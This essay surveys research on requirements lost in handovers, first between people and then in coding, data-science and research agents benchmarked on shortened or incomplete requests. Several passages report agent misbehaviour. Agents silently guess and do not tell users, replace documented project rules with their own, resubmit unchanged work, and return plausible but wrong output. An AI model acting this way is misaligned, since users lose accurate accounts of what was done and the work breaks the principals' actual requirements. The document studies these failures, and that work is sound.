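Once someone has written the requirements down, other people have to work from them. Bjarnason, Wnuk and Regnell (2011), in *Requirements are Slipping Through the Gaps*, studied this stage at a company of about 5,000 people that makes embedded systems (software built into devices). A major release there added 60 to 80 features, which the requirements staff turned into 700 to 1,000 detailed requirements for 20 to 25 development teams. The researchers interviewed nine employees in requirements, development and testing, then presented the findings to seven others, most of whom agreed with all but one of the causes and effects they had identified.

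The interviews pointed to four causes of communication gaps:

- the size of the organisation and the complexity of its products
- people's poor understanding of each other's roles
- changes in who was responsible as a project went on
- the lack of a clear overall goal

The worst point was the start of coding, when new people who did not know the requirements took over. From then on, the teams more or less ignored the requirements. One requirements leader said that developers quite often built something different unless someone kept checking.

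Bjarnason and colleagues list nine effects, including disappointed customers, wasted work and poor quality. One of them complicates the advice to go back to the source. Developers changed requirements while coding, sometimes without telling the people who maintained the specification. Testers then worked from the old text and reported errors in functions that behaved as the developers now intended.

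The researchers were surprised to find that a detailed specification can widen the gap, because people assume that they no longer need to talk once a thorough document exists. One project manager, however, believed that distance improved quality, because testers who compete with developers look harder for faults.

In a case study at another company, *Impact of requirements volatility on software architecture* (2019), Dasanayake, Aaramaa and colleagues interviewed 15 people who designed software for different teams at a European firm with more than 900 employees. Most of the teams had no contact with actual customers. They received requirements from a *product owner*, an employee who represents the customer inside the company, or from someone else in the organisation, and some requests had already passed through several units. The product owners also changed. One interviewee had seen three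 in three years and said the current one did not know the product.

The entries in the teams' task lists were often a couple of lines long, and some were only a name. Designers and testers had to guess what would satisfy the customer. The interviewees believed that each handover distorted the information further, which fits the compounding formula from the previous sections. But Dasanayake and colleagues interviewed only people who received the requirements, and did not compare any original request with the version that arrived.

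Both studies cover a single company, and other firms work differently. For *The State-of-Practice in Requirements Elicitation*, Palomares, Franch and colleagues (2021) interviewed 24 practitioners at 12 Swedish companies. They found that customers often help work out requirements, except at companies that develop for a general market instead of for particular clients, as the embedded-systems company does.

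*Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering* (Méndez Fernández, Wagner and colleagues, 2016) reports the 2014–15 round of NaPiRE, a series of international surveys of the same name about requirements work. Representatives of 228 companies in 10 countries chose the five most critical problems from a list of 21. The most common choice was incomplete or hidden requirements, at 48% of companies, followed by poor communication between the team and the customer, at 41%.

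| Problem | Companies that chose it | Of those, how many blamed it for project failures |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete or hidden requirements | 109 | 43 (39%) |
| Poor communication with the customer | 93 | 45 (48%) |
| Changing goals or requirements | 76 | 39 (51%) |
| Requirements too abstract | 76 | 28 (37%) |

The 48% is the share of companies that ranked the problem among their worst, and it does not measure how many requirements each company was missing. The category also combines requirements that nobody discovered with requirements that someone knew and did not pass on. Respondents most often attributed the problem to inexperienced or poorly qualified staff, and only about 4% of the causes they gave concerned a missing check for completeness. One person answered for each company or business unit, and nearly a third of the companies were Brazilian.

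### Working from a text that is wrong

Interviews and surveys collect opinions about causes. In *Does Quality of Requirements Specifications matter?*, Mund, Femmer and colleagues (2017) tested one of these causes directly. They put errors into a real company's requirements and gave the requirements to 41 students, who had 45 minutes to write tests for the system and could not ask questions.

About half the students received a version of a passage on importing data that contained two errors. In the obvious one, the passage called for an error message instead of an import when the data were complete and valid. In the other, which was easy to miss, an automatic plausibility check replaced the staff member's approval that the correct version required before imported records became active.

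| Version of the text | Students who noticed the error | Students who wrote a correct test |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | – | 100% |
| Obvious error | 80% | 47% |
| Subtle error | 0% | 0% |

A third of the students who received the faulty text noticed the obvious error but did not correct it in their tests. Nobody noticed the subtle one. Half the students in the experiment had just listened to a briefing that described the system's purpose and the correct behaviour in both cases, including the manual approval, but they did no better on the subtle error than the others.

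The equivalent in the refund example would be a summary that replaced the manager's approval with an automatic check. A reader with background knowledge might not notice such a change without comparing the two versions.

The experiment was small. The percentages are consistent with only about 15 answers from students with the faulty text, and a sample that small could contain no detections even if the true detection rate were nearly one in five. The students were not professional testers, and a short briefing is a poor substitute for years in a job. Mund and colleagues expect missing information to do as much damage as wrong information, but they did not test this.

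To test the effect of awkward wording, the researchers also gave every student some requirements phrased as negatives, such as "The user cannot select more than one company at a time" instead of "The user may only select one company at a time". When students wrote a test for a negative requirement, it was correct about as often as a test for the positive version. Students left negative requirements untested in 51% of cases and positive ones in 38%, but this difference could be due to chance.

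### Language models in the analyst's place

Researchers have begun to use language models to do the analyst's work. *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations* (Sivakumar, Lochner and colleagues, 2026) describes *LENS*, a system that reads interview transcripts and writes user stories, each linked to the supporting passage and its time in the recording. The researchers tried it with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken, on 12 interviews at a cybersecurity company. The interviews lasted about an hour each and averaged nearly 9,000 words.

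At its best setting, the system found every requirement that the interviewees had stated, but 27% of the requirements it labelled as stated were not on the researchers' list. The results depended heavily on *temperature*, a setting that controls how much a model's output varies. At the highest temperature, the system missed 6% of the stated requirements, and 59% of its output was not on the list.

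These percentages imply that the 12 interviews contained only about 16 stated requirements, so one or two more errors would change them noticeably. The researchers also chose the best of four settings using the same interviews on which they report the result, so a new set of interviews might give a lower score.

The interviewees mostly discussed how they worked and what annoyed them. A second step of *LENS* inferred unstated requirements from this and from a description of the company's software. For example, one team's leaders spent two hours a month per analyst listening to recorded calls, and the system proposed transcribing and screening the calls automatically. Two company experts who had not helped write the paper judged on average that 75% of such proposals would be useful, but they were rating whether a proposal would save time, not whether the interviewee wanted it. Sivakumar and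 colleagues treat the proposals as material for the next conversation, and the summer-camp experiment shows why that conversation is necessary.

*Generative Goal Modeling* (2025) uses a language model to check the human analyst's work. Analysts sometimes miss a requirement in a transcript or add one from their own knowledge, and the method looks for both mistakes by testing whether each requirement follows from something in the transcript. It can catch these mistakes, but it can't find something the customer wanted but never mentioned.

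Models do less well when they have to conduct the interview themselves. *ReqElicitGym* (2026) tested seven models as interviewers and found that they uncovered only a limited share of the requirements users left implicit. In *From Chat to Interview*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2026) improved on earlier methods by giving the model a structured list of subjects to cover, like the one an experienced analyst would have.

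### How far this applies to agents

If a team keeps its interviews, an agent can avoid some of these problems by reading them instead of relying only on a two-line task description. A person needs over half an hour to read one of the cybersecurity transcripts, and few developers would read all 12 before starting a task. An agent can read them all in minutes and return to any passage later.

Many projects, however, have no complete record to return to. Mund and colleagues also surveyed staff at a large multinational company, where only 15 of 31 project teams had written down every requirement they had identified. People learned the rest by talking. Of the projects in which respondents needed to know the requirements, 94% used meetings or workshops to pass them on, 87% used personal conversations, and 74% used a written specification. An agent that receives only the specification misses what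 people said in those conversations and may have no indication that they took place.

Years of shared work also help people interpret a short instruction. The support staff whom managers rated highly knew the product and spoke to the developers constantly. A sub-agent that starts each task in a new conversation is more like the developers who took over when coding began, and it can't ask anyone who remembers why a requirement exists unless someone gives it a way to do so. An agent's broad knowledge of how software usually works, which it gets from training, may lead it to bring up security, as the student analysts did, but it can't learn one company's approval limit that way.

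Some of the human causes don't apply to agents in the same form. An agent has no position to protect against a rival department, and it doesn't get bored by a long specification. But people in rival departments still write the documents it receives. If a marketing team has replaced the customers' requirements with its own, as happened at one of the companies that Keil and Carmel visited, even an accurate reading of the document won't tell the agent what the customers asked for.

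The students who wrote tests were in much the same position as an agent working from a summary, because they had a fixed text, little time and nobody to ask. Half of them had heard the correct rule once but could not replay the briefing. An agent with access to the original can find the missing approval by comparing the two texts. But nothing in the faulty text would prompt it to do so, because an automatic plausibility check is a sensible design.

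## Coding agents given a short request in place of the full specification

Researchers can test an agent in much the same position as those students. They take a programming task with a full description and a known solution, shorten the description, and compare how often the agent succeeds with each version. The results apply to everyday work only if the shortened description resembles what developers type.

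### What developers type

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects logs of real sessions between developers and coding agents. The developers installed a tool that records each session and links it to the code they kept, and they chose to publish the logs. The September 2026 release contains almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 projects and about 229,000 user messages. These developers are early adopters who work on public code, so requests inside companies may look different.

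*RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) used an earlier, smaller release to compare such requests with the tasks in SWE-bench, a widely used family of coding benchmarks. Each SWE-bench task starts from an issue filed about a real project on the code-hosting site GitHub. The agent receives the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and it *resolves* the task if its changes pass a set of tests. The comparison included SWE-bench Verified, 500 tasks that professional developers had screened for clear descriptions and fair tests, and SWE-bench Pro, 731 harder tasks.

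Of the developers' requests, 88% contained only a statement of the bug or the wanted feature, sometimes with minor extras such as a link or a date, compared with 7% of the SWE-bench descriptions. The statement appeared without any extras in 64% of the requests and 2.5% of the descriptions. The table shows how often the other kinds of content appeared.

| Content | Developers' requests | SWE-bench descriptions |
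|---|---|---|
| Bug fix: the behaviour wanted instead | 5% | 74% |
| Bug fix: steps that reproduce the bug | 9% | 67% |
| Bug fix: environment, such as software versions | 3% | 26% |
| Feature: the motivation for it | 9% | 96% |

The difference in length is smaller than these figures suggest. Developers' requests averaged 1,427 characters, while the averages for four coding benchmarks ranged from 1,672 to 2,776. Long pasted error messages, which Kim and colleagues count as part of the problem statement, probably raise the developers' average, so a request can be long and still not say what the program should do.

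The comparison covers only the first message of each session. In the larger release, a session averages about 13 messages, and many users supply details as they go. Baumann and colleagues found that the most common type of user was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps the same goal throughout and corrects the agent's work precisely. These users give part of their specification in later messages.

Kim and colleagues also removed any first message that the user had not written. They discarded 871 of 1,589 candidates, including 523 plans that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had produced. So about a third of the candidate sessions began with an agent's plan, and the 88% figure applies only to the 718 requests that people wrote.

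In Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent or pushed back on about half of all turns (a turn is one user message and the agent's response). That figure doesn't measure how often a short request misled the agent, because pushback includes reporting ordinary bugs and changing one's mind as well as supplying missing context. A language model labelled the messages, and in a check it agreed with people about whether a message was pushback in 79 of 100 cases. The data also leave out some of the worst failures, because the tool never published a session if the user abandoned the agent's work entirely.

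### Five hundred issues reduced to summaries

In *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured what happens when an agent receives a summary of an issue. To build their benchmark, later named Ambig-SWE, they had OpenAI's GPT-4o summarise all 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified and told it to make each summary too abstract for an agent to solve the issue from it.

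The summaries kept about 18% of the words in the issues on average, and less than 9% of the named items. One of them described a method that fails on a certain kind of input, unlike its counterpart, but gave the name of neither. Agents then worked under three conditions:

- the full issue, together with the developers' discussion of it
- the summary alone
- the summary and a simulated user, whom the agent had to question but could approach no more than three times

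GPT-4o also played the user. It had the full issue, the discussion and a list of the files that needed changing. If a question went beyond these, it replied that it didn't have the information. The table gives the share of issues that each of the four original models resolved. Several figures are approximate because they are calculated from ratios and comparisons that Vijayvargiya and colleagues report.

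| Model | Summary alone | Summary and questions | Full issue and discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | below 40% | 40% | about 50% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | about 15% | 27% | about 34% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 5% to 7% | about 7% | about 12% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | about 4% or less | about 5% | about 9% |

For Haiku, the summary cut the success rate by more than half, and asking questions recovered somewhat more than half of the loss. Every model, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen 3 Coder, which the researchers added later, did significantly better with questions than without, and significantly better again with the full issue. The paper reports inconsistent success rates for the two later models, so the table omits them.

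These success rates are now out of date. Vals AI, which tests models, lists at least 24 entries that score 80% or more on SWE-bench. *Ask or Assume* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) reports that a system built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 resolved 69.4% of tasks on another version of SWE-bench Verified with details missing. The system used separate agents to spot missing information and to write the code. But missing information can still lower stronger agents' success rates. In HiL-Bench, a test of whether coding agents know when to ask for help, Trinh, Luu and colleagues found that agents with full information succeeded at least once in three attempts on 80–90% of tasks. When agents had partial information and a way to ask for more, the best reached about 30%.

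Asking questions helped the Ambig-SWE agents partly because the answers told them where to look in the code. Sonnet 3.5 resolved 60% of the issues for which it obtained file locations and 38% of the others. Haiku resolved 37% and 25%. A file location saves the agent a search, which mattered because these models had only 30 steps per task, but it isn't part of what the principal wants, and the original issue may not have contained it. The issues on which agents asked for locations may also have differed from the rest, so the answers may not account for the whole gap.

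The models that asked better questions looked at the code first. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged four questions and Qwen 3 Coder averaged six, but Sonnet gathered almost as much information because it asked only for what it couldn't find in the code. Qwen asked immediately, and some of its questions were about details it could have looked up.

### Whether models noticed the gap

In the main experiment, agents had to ask questions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues also tested whether agents would recognise on their own when they needed to ask. They randomly gave the agents either a full issue or a summary and recorded whether they asked anything in their first three turns. When the instructions didn't mention questions, the models almost never asked any, even when given a summary.

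The researchers then tried instructions of different strengths. In the neutral version, they told the agent to ask if anything was unclear. In the strong version, they warned it that success depended on having every relevant detail and told it to ask even about minor gaps. The table shows how often each model asked.

| Model | Neutral, summary | Neutral, full issue | Strong, summary | Strong, full issue |
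|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 8% | 82% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% | 0% | 90% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% | 0% | 34% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 69% | 30% | 6% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 46% | 94% | 93% |

A model that recognises missing information should ask questions often when given a summary and seldom when given the full issue. Sonnet 4 came closest to this, and stronger encouragement to ask made it question summaries more often and full issues less often. Llama asked about as often with either text. DeepSeek asked less when the researchers encouraged it more, and Qwen never asked. For most of these models, an instruction to ask questions changed how often they asked but didn't make them much better at judging when to ask.

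Some of the questions counted as unnecessary may have been sensible. One full issue is a request for plain-text printing of a type of mathematical function, with hardly any further detail, so a careful developer might well have asked what the output should look like.

In another way, the test was easier than everyday work. The summaries were so abstract that an agent could tell from their wording that something was missing. The user's sentence about refunds in the first section reads like a complete, if informal, request, although it omits four of the eight requirements. Sonnet 4's success on very vague summaries doesn't show that it would notice one missing rule in a text that sounds specific.

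In the *SWE-chat* logs of normal use, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns. Many turns need no clarification, since users also ask agents to explain code or save their work. When the user wanted code written or changed, the rate across all agents was 6.8%. The logs also contain 8,601 calls to a dedicated question tool, roughly one for every two sessions. Agents asked far less often than users corrected them, but Baumann and colleagues didn't check which corrections a question would have prevented.

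### Requests modelled on real ones

The summaries in Ambig-SWE removed far more than a typical user would leave out, and later work tried to stay closer to real requests. *Saving SWE-Bench* (Garg, Steenhoek and Huang, 2026) rewrote benchmark tasks as user-style requests, following patterns from developers' real interactions. Kim and colleagues point out that the rewriting changed several properties at once, so if an agent does worse, the cause could be missing content or unfamiliar phrasing.

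Kim and colleagues changed the content and style of SWE-bench descriptions separately. To change the content, they had GPT-5.4 assign each part of a description to a category, such as desired behaviour or reproduction steps, without rewording it. They could then delete one category and leave the others intact. To change the style, they had GPT-5.4 rewrite the text in the casual, imperative style of the *SWE-chat* requests while preserving code, error messages and file paths. They checked samples from both steps by hand.

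The method requires the original description to contain every category, and 381 tasks qualified (192 bug fixes and 189 feature requests). In the main test, about three quarters of these kept only the problem statement, and the rest also kept the minor extras. These proportions match those among the developers' least detailed requests. One such task asks the agent to fix an error about duplicate glossary terms that differ only in capitalization, and includes the warning message. The agent must decide whether the program should treat the two spellings as separate terms or just stop showing the warning.

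Seven models attempted each version three times, and all of them did worse on the realistic requests. Their success rates fell by an average of 6.4 percentage points, or about 14% of the original rates. DeepSeek V4 Pro and its smaller version had the largest drops, with Pro falling from 53.9% to 45.9%. MiniMax M3 had the smallest, from 34.1% to 30.1%. Six of the seven models also cost slightly more to run, probably because they searched the code for what the request had left out.

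The models' ranking also changed. MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth to second, passing a model that cost about two and a half times as much per task. A team that chose a model by its score on full specifications could therefore pay more without getting better results from short requests.

Kim and colleagues then tested four of the models with one kind of content removed at a time. Each row below gives the average effect in percentage points.

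| Change to the description | Effect on tasks resolved |
|---|---|
| Bug fixes: casual style, same content | 0.0 |
| Bug fixes: remove extras, environment and reproduction steps | −1.8 |
| Bug fixes: then remove desired behaviour | −8.0 |
| Feature requests: casual style, same content | −1.8 |
| Feature requests: remove motivation | −3.4 |

Desired behaviour mattered most. Removing it lowered all four models' scores by at least 7 points, a statistically significant drop for each. For two of the models, adding it to other combinations of content helped every time, by 6 to 10 points. The evidence for motivation is weaker, since only one model showed a significant loss and the average may depend heavily on a few projects. No change in style had a significant effect. Agents apparently work well from a blunt, casual request as long as it states the result the user wants.

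Removing desired behaviour may have had a large effect partly because of how SWE-bench Pro is built. Its tasks come with an extra list of requirements describing the behaviour that the tests check, and Kim and colleagues merged this list into the description before dividing it into categories. In a bug fix, much of the list probably ended up under desired behaviour, so removing that category also removed text written to match the tests. In a feature request, similar text would count as part of the feature and stay in. This might help explain why bug fixes lost 9.1 points in the main test and feature requests only 3.7. Kim and colleagues' simpler explanation is that a feature request already describes what the user wants, and both explanations could be true.

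They did not test the strongest models available at the time. A stronger model might infer more from the code or make a more elaborate version of the same wrong guess, and these results don't show which.

### Reading the drop in scores

Ambig-SWE's summaries leave out much more of the original task description than RealSWE's requests do. Claude Haiku 3.5 kept a little under half of its full-issue success rate when given Ambig-SWE's summaries, while Claude Haiku 4.5 kept 87% of its original rate when given RealSWE's requests. The second model is newer and the tasks differ, so the amount of missing detail can't explain the whole difference, but it is a good reason not to treat the Ambig-SWE figure as the effect of an ordinary short request.

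Even RealSWE doesn't shorten requests the way a person would. A user who writes "this crashes on empty input" may leave out the desired behaviour because it seems obvious, and often it is. Kim and colleagues removed it whether it was obvious or not, so the 8-point loss they report may overstate the loss to users. On the other hand, agents working on SWE-bench Pro tasks still received a separate description of function names and inputs where one existed, which few users would supply.

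Users can also correct a misunderstanding in their next message, whereas each RealSWE run had only one request. In practice, a short request may therefore lead to an extra round of correction instead of a failed task. SWE-Interact, a benchmark from Scale Labs, tests this kind of session with a simulated user who reveals requirements over several turns.

Memorization, by contrast, probably raises the scores of agents given only a summary. The issues and their fixes are public, so a model may have seen them in training. The first version of *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* warns that such leakage could let models guess the missing details. It describes Sonnet 3.5's performance with the summaries alone as surprising, on the grounds that a person could tell little from them about what the issues required.

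Given a summary of an issue about two-digit years in dates, Qwen 3 Coder cited general standards, concluded that the program's cutoff year was wrong, and made a correct change after exploring little of the code. Vijayvargiya and colleagues suggest that it may have learned the standards in training, but a model that remembered the original issue could have behaved the same way.

If a model memorized a task during training, that helps it more when it has only a summary than when it has the full issue. The measured loss from using a summary would then be too small, and an agent working on private code could lose more. Neither experiment shows how much more. Repeating the comparison on issues written after the model's training would give a better estimate.

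The tests detect only some errors. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified and applied them to 11,041 solutions from 30 leading agents. The original tests had accepted all of these solutions, but the new tests rejected almost 20% of them. If agents with less information make more of the errors that the original tests miss, those tests understate the harm of shortening the request.

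Tests can also be too strict. If a test requires a function name that appeared only in the full issue, an agent may fail even though its program does everything the principal cares about. RealSWE reduces this problem by describing function names separately.

The resolve rate also doesn't measure whether agents followed side constraints, such as Ambig-SWE's instructions to make minimal changes and leave the test files alone.

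A failed task also doesn't show which error the agent made. It may have used up its steps before finding the right file, left out a requirement, or replaced the principal's rule with its own. Kim and colleagues' results show which kind of missing content does the most damage, but not what the agents did in its place. Finding that out would require comparing the failed solutions with the full descriptions, much as Liu and colleagues did in their audit of 100 failed runs.

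An agent that guesses silently also gets the same score as one that makes the same guess and tells the user. If the agent reports "I treated the two spellings as separate terms", the user can correct the mistake in one message. Without that report, the user may not find it until the glossary is in use.

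## Coding and research agents whose user is missing facts or mistaken

In the experiments with shortened issues, someone still had the full description, so a good question could recover a missing detail. Sometimes nobody in the conversation has the right information, because the user may never have known about a requirement or may believe something false about the system. If the agent asks, the user will say "I don't know" or repeat the mistake, so the agent has to find the facts in the code, the logs or the data.

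### Stated, inferred and true requirements

Liu and colleagues released *TiGanEval*, a benchmark for this situation, in October 2026. In their checkout example, where a plain retry charges some customers twice, the *stated requirements* are those in the user's request for a retry module. The *true requirements* are everything the finished work must satisfy, including that each order is charged exactly once. The *inferred requirements* are the agent's estimate of the true ones. This estimate starts from the instruction and can improve as the agent reads the project.

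The missing rule about single charges is an elicitation loss because the user never knew it, but the agent can learn the rule by reading the payment records.

The benchmark has 40 software tasks and 24 research tasks, each with five true requirements. Liu and colleagues started from fully specified tasks, used a system based on Claude Opus 5 to turn them into tasks whose user knows only part of what is needed, and had people review every one. The user's first instruction covers none of the requirements in 39% of the tasks, one in 50% and two in 11%. The agent can work out the rest from the code, the records or experiments it is free to run.

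Agents worked under three conditions:

- *literal*: the incomplete instruction, which the agent had to treat as the complete specification
- *partial*: the same instruction, with advice to treat the user's messages as evidence, to expect that they might be incomplete or wrong about causes, and to inspect the project
- *full*: the same advice, with an instruction that stated all five requirements

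In the first two conditions, an agent could submit its work up to four times. After a failed submission, a simulated user described one visible consequence, such as an order charged twice, without knowing the rule behind it. The table shows how often the eight strongest models in the study met all five requirements.

| Model | Literal, first submission | Partial, first submission | Partial, within four | Full, first submission |
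|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3% | 11% | 30% | 64% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2% | 5% | 28% | 69% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0% | 3% | 23% | 61% |
| Kimi K3 | 3% | 22% | 59% | 75% |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 11% | 28% | 63% | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19% | 25% | 61% | 81% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 9% | 11% | 31% | 78% |
| MiMo V2.6 Flash | 6% | 19% | 45% | 83% |

On the first submission, the models scored 53 to 67 percentage points lower in the partial condition than in the full condition, even though the agents in the partial condition had been advised that the user might be wrong. The advice did help, since agents that received it met 16 to 34 percentage points more of the individual requirements than agents that took the instruction literally. Liu and colleagues did not test any Claude or Gemini models as agents. They also tested four small models, but these mostly failed even with full instructions,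 so little can be learned from them about missing requirements.

### Feedback and planning

Even with four submissions, the models scored 16 to 47 points lower than they had with full instructions and only one attempt.

The tasks were difficult partly because the simulated user reported a symptom and the agent had to work out the rule. In one task, the user reports that a program did not release a network connection after a response ended. The requirement also covers responses that fail or that the caller abandons halfway, so an agent can fix the reported case and leave the other two broken. Across the eight models, 40% of the requirements behind reported problems were still unmet two submissions later. The same models met 84% of these requirements when the instruction stated the rule.

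Another task asks for a nightly check that compares each service's settings with an approved list. GPT-5.6 Luna's first version met one of five requirements. When the user complained about duplicate records, Luna fixed them by adopting the project's definition of a record, which also satisfied a requirement nobody had mentioned. Luna met all five by its fourth submission. GPT-5.6 Sol's first version met two requirements, and Sol never met more, because it removed the reported symptom and then resubmitted unchanged work twice.

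Liu and colleagues also tried a planning phase with three models. The agent first investigated the project without being able to edit it, then wrote a plan and carried it out. None of the three succeeded more often. Kimi K3's success rate fell from 22% to 17% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's from 25% to 22%, differences of only three and two tasks. The share of individual requirements they met fell by 11 to 14 points, which is less likely to be due to chance. The agents often stopped exploring too early and then carried out a plan that covered only part of the task. A planning phase that required the agent to open particular records might do better, but Liu and colleagues did not test one.

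### What the failed agents did with the evidence

To find out what went wrong, Liu and colleagues audited 100 failed runs from the partial condition and gave each one main cause.

| Main cause of failure | Runs |
|---|---|
| The agent replaced a rule the project documents with its own | 25 |
| A test run by the agent printed the violation, and it changed nothing | 21 |
| The agent repaired the reported case but not the rule behind it | 11 |
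| The agent followed the user's mistaken belief against the records | 10 |
| The agent never ran the experiment that would have settled the matter | 5 |
| A repair broke a requirement that the work already met | 4 |
| The agent broke down, for example by repeating the same call | 24 |

The agents went against the project more often because of their own ideas than because of the user's. A warning about mistaken users would therefore address only the 10 runs in which the agent followed a mistaken user. In another 21 runs, the agent had already produced the evidence it needed, so giving it more to read would probably not have helped. The counts combine different models, and 14 of the 24 breakdowns came from the small ones.

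### How often this happens in real sessions

The tasks are artificial, so Liu and colleagues also had annotators read 100 real sessions from the *SWE-chat* collection. In 56% of them, the first instruction left out requirements that later proved necessary. Of the useful requirements users added later in those sessions, 52% could have been inferred beforehand.

For the second figure, the annotators asked whether an agent could have inferred a requirement from everything that came before the user's message, including errors and results from the agent's own work. An agent reading the project at the start of the session would have had less information. The annotators also knew what the user eventually asked for, which makes an inference look more obvious than it was. Even on this generous count, nearly half of the later requirements had to come from the user.

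### Why the loss is so much larger than in RealSWE

*RealSWE*'s realistic requests, which still stated the bug or the wanted feature, lowered success by only 6.4 points on average. *TiGanEval*'s instructions cover an average of 0.7 of five requirements, and some suggest a wrong approach. In one task, the user proposes splitting database commands at every comma, although some of the quoted values contain commas. The agent's starting code may already implement the user's mistaken idea.

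The missing information is also harder to recover than in an ordinary project, where comments, tests and function names reveal what the developers wanted. When Liu and colleagues' system built a task, it deleted statements of the design and kept records that show what happened but not why. The agent has to generalise from those records, and the user can't confirm whether it has done so correctly.

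Scoring also explains part of the difference, because an agent that misses any one of the five requirements fails the task. If the requirements are independent, a fall from 90% to 60% on each one cuts success on the task from 59% to 8%. On individual requirements, the eight models lost 23 to 43 points, still far more than in *RealSWE*.

The system that built the tasks ran each one with full and partial instructions to check that the results differed. The 53 to 67 points therefore measure an ability under demanding conditions and don't predict how often a developer's short request will fail.

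### Requirements that ordinary issues leave out

*SWE-RPG* (Zhou, Chong and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 163 bug fixes and feature requests from 31 projects, with nothing removed from the issues. Zhou and colleagues compared each issue with the developers' discussion and eventual fix, and listed what someone would need to know that the issue did not fully specify. The issues averaged about 300 words but still left an average of 4.5 such points implicit.

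One issue concerns OpenRefine, a tool for cleaning data. When it imports tab-separated files, it strips spaces from the ends of values even if the user has turned that option off. The issue does not mention that the way comma-separated files are imported must stay the same. The same code imports both formats, so an agent that fixes the problem for every format also changes how comma-separated files are imported, which nobody asked it to do.

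Three coding agents, each combined with six models, resolved 31.5% of the tasks on average, and the best combination resolved 49.7%. For each failed run, a language model identified the first stage where the agent went wrong. The first error was a missed requirement in 24.5% to 46.0% of all runs, depending on the combination, and this was the most common cause of failure for most combinations.

Counting only the first error favours this conclusion, because a run that both missed a requirement and contained bad code counts as a requirement failure even if the code would have failed anyway. Zhou and colleagues also worked backwards from the developers' fix, so some of the implicit points may be choices that one team happened to make. The result is still useful alongside *TiGanEval* because the gaps in this study are ones that people left in real issues.

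### Research requirements that fail no test

When software fails to meet a requirement, it usually misbehaves visibly. For example, if a checkout must not charge a customer twice, an agent can run it twice and see the second charge. Research requirements often concern the range of values to test, the comparison group or the budget for each method, and a program that violates them still runs normally. If an agent compares two methods but tunes only one, the code finishes and the results table looks normal. The agent can learn that the study called for equal tuning only by reading the team's records of how the study was set up.

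Liu and colleagues' results fit this explanation. With partial instructions, the eight models achieved 56% to 81% of their full-instruction scores on the software tasks, but only 30% to 66% on the research tasks. Four of the eight solved no research tasks on their first submission, and the best solved two of 24. After four submissions with feedback, the models reached 87% of their full-instruction scores on software and 57% on research. The research tasks were harder even with full instructions, but comparing each model with its own full-instruction score adjusts for that.

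Silent errors are also common in data analysis. *Fail Loudly* (2026) examined 580 zero-scoring runs by a data-analysis agent that repeatedly checks its own work. In 405 of them (70%), the agent returned output that looked normal but was wrong. In one case, it combined two top-five lists without a way to match their entries and produced a tidy table of 25 rows.

### When the data can't settle the question

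Unlike in *TiGanEval*, the agent in *Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues, 2026) can't find the missing fact. The researchers took 51 data-science tasks that ask for a model to predict one column of a table, gave that column a meaningless name, and added a second column that was about as plausible and as easy to predict. For example, a request to predict the number of bicycle rentals became a request to predict "value", with columns called "val_1" and "val_2".

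| Model | Wrong column, no question | Wrong column, one question allowed | Score: clear task | Score: ambiguous task | Score: one question allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39% | 4% | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43% | 2% | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 47% | 18% | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59% | 4% | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63% | 24% | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.52 |

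The agents picked the wrong column 39% to 63% of the time, which is unsurprising because a random guess would be wrong about half the time. Their real fault was not reporting that they had guessed. Nobody had invited them to ask questions, but they could have mentioned the ambiguity when they delivered the work. Some agents noted it while working, but at most 4% of final answers mentioned it in a way that would let a user correct the choice.

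A second set of 61 tasks made clear which column to predict but left out the measure of success. Agents optimised for the wrong measure in 5% to 18% of runs. In another 8% to 49%, they made no real attempt and submitted something such as a constant prediction. One task needed a ranking of requests by how likely they were to succeed, but the agent returned only yes or no for each.

Asking one question recovered much of the loss in both sets. The answers came from a model that was always available and truthful, so real users would probably help less. The agents were also inconsistent about when to ask. Under instructions that discouraged unnecessary questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked about 94% of the ambiguous columns and none of the clear ones. Under the same instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 asked about 5% of the missing measures and GPT-5.4 asked about none. Two columns with meaningless names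 are obviously ambiguous, but an agent can fill in a familiar measure without noticing that it has made a choice.

### When a paper is the summary

Researchers also ask agents to reproduce a published result from the paper that reports it. The paper summarizes the original work and leaves out many of the decisions recorded in the original code. *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge* (2026) tried to reproduce 13 astrophysics papers from *Nature* and found that 11 had at least one gap that left more than one way to proceed. In the social sciences, *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) traced many of the differences between reproduced and published results to missing details about how to code variables, filter data or estimate effects.

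A paper can also be wrong about its own method. *RECLAIM* (2026), which tests whether agents can reproduce machine-learning results, found seven cases where a paper's account of a setting contradicted the released configuration or model description. An agent that follows such a paper exactly runs a different experiment from the one those materials describe. The agent can find the conflict by comparing the paper with them, but may not be able to tell which setting produced the published number.

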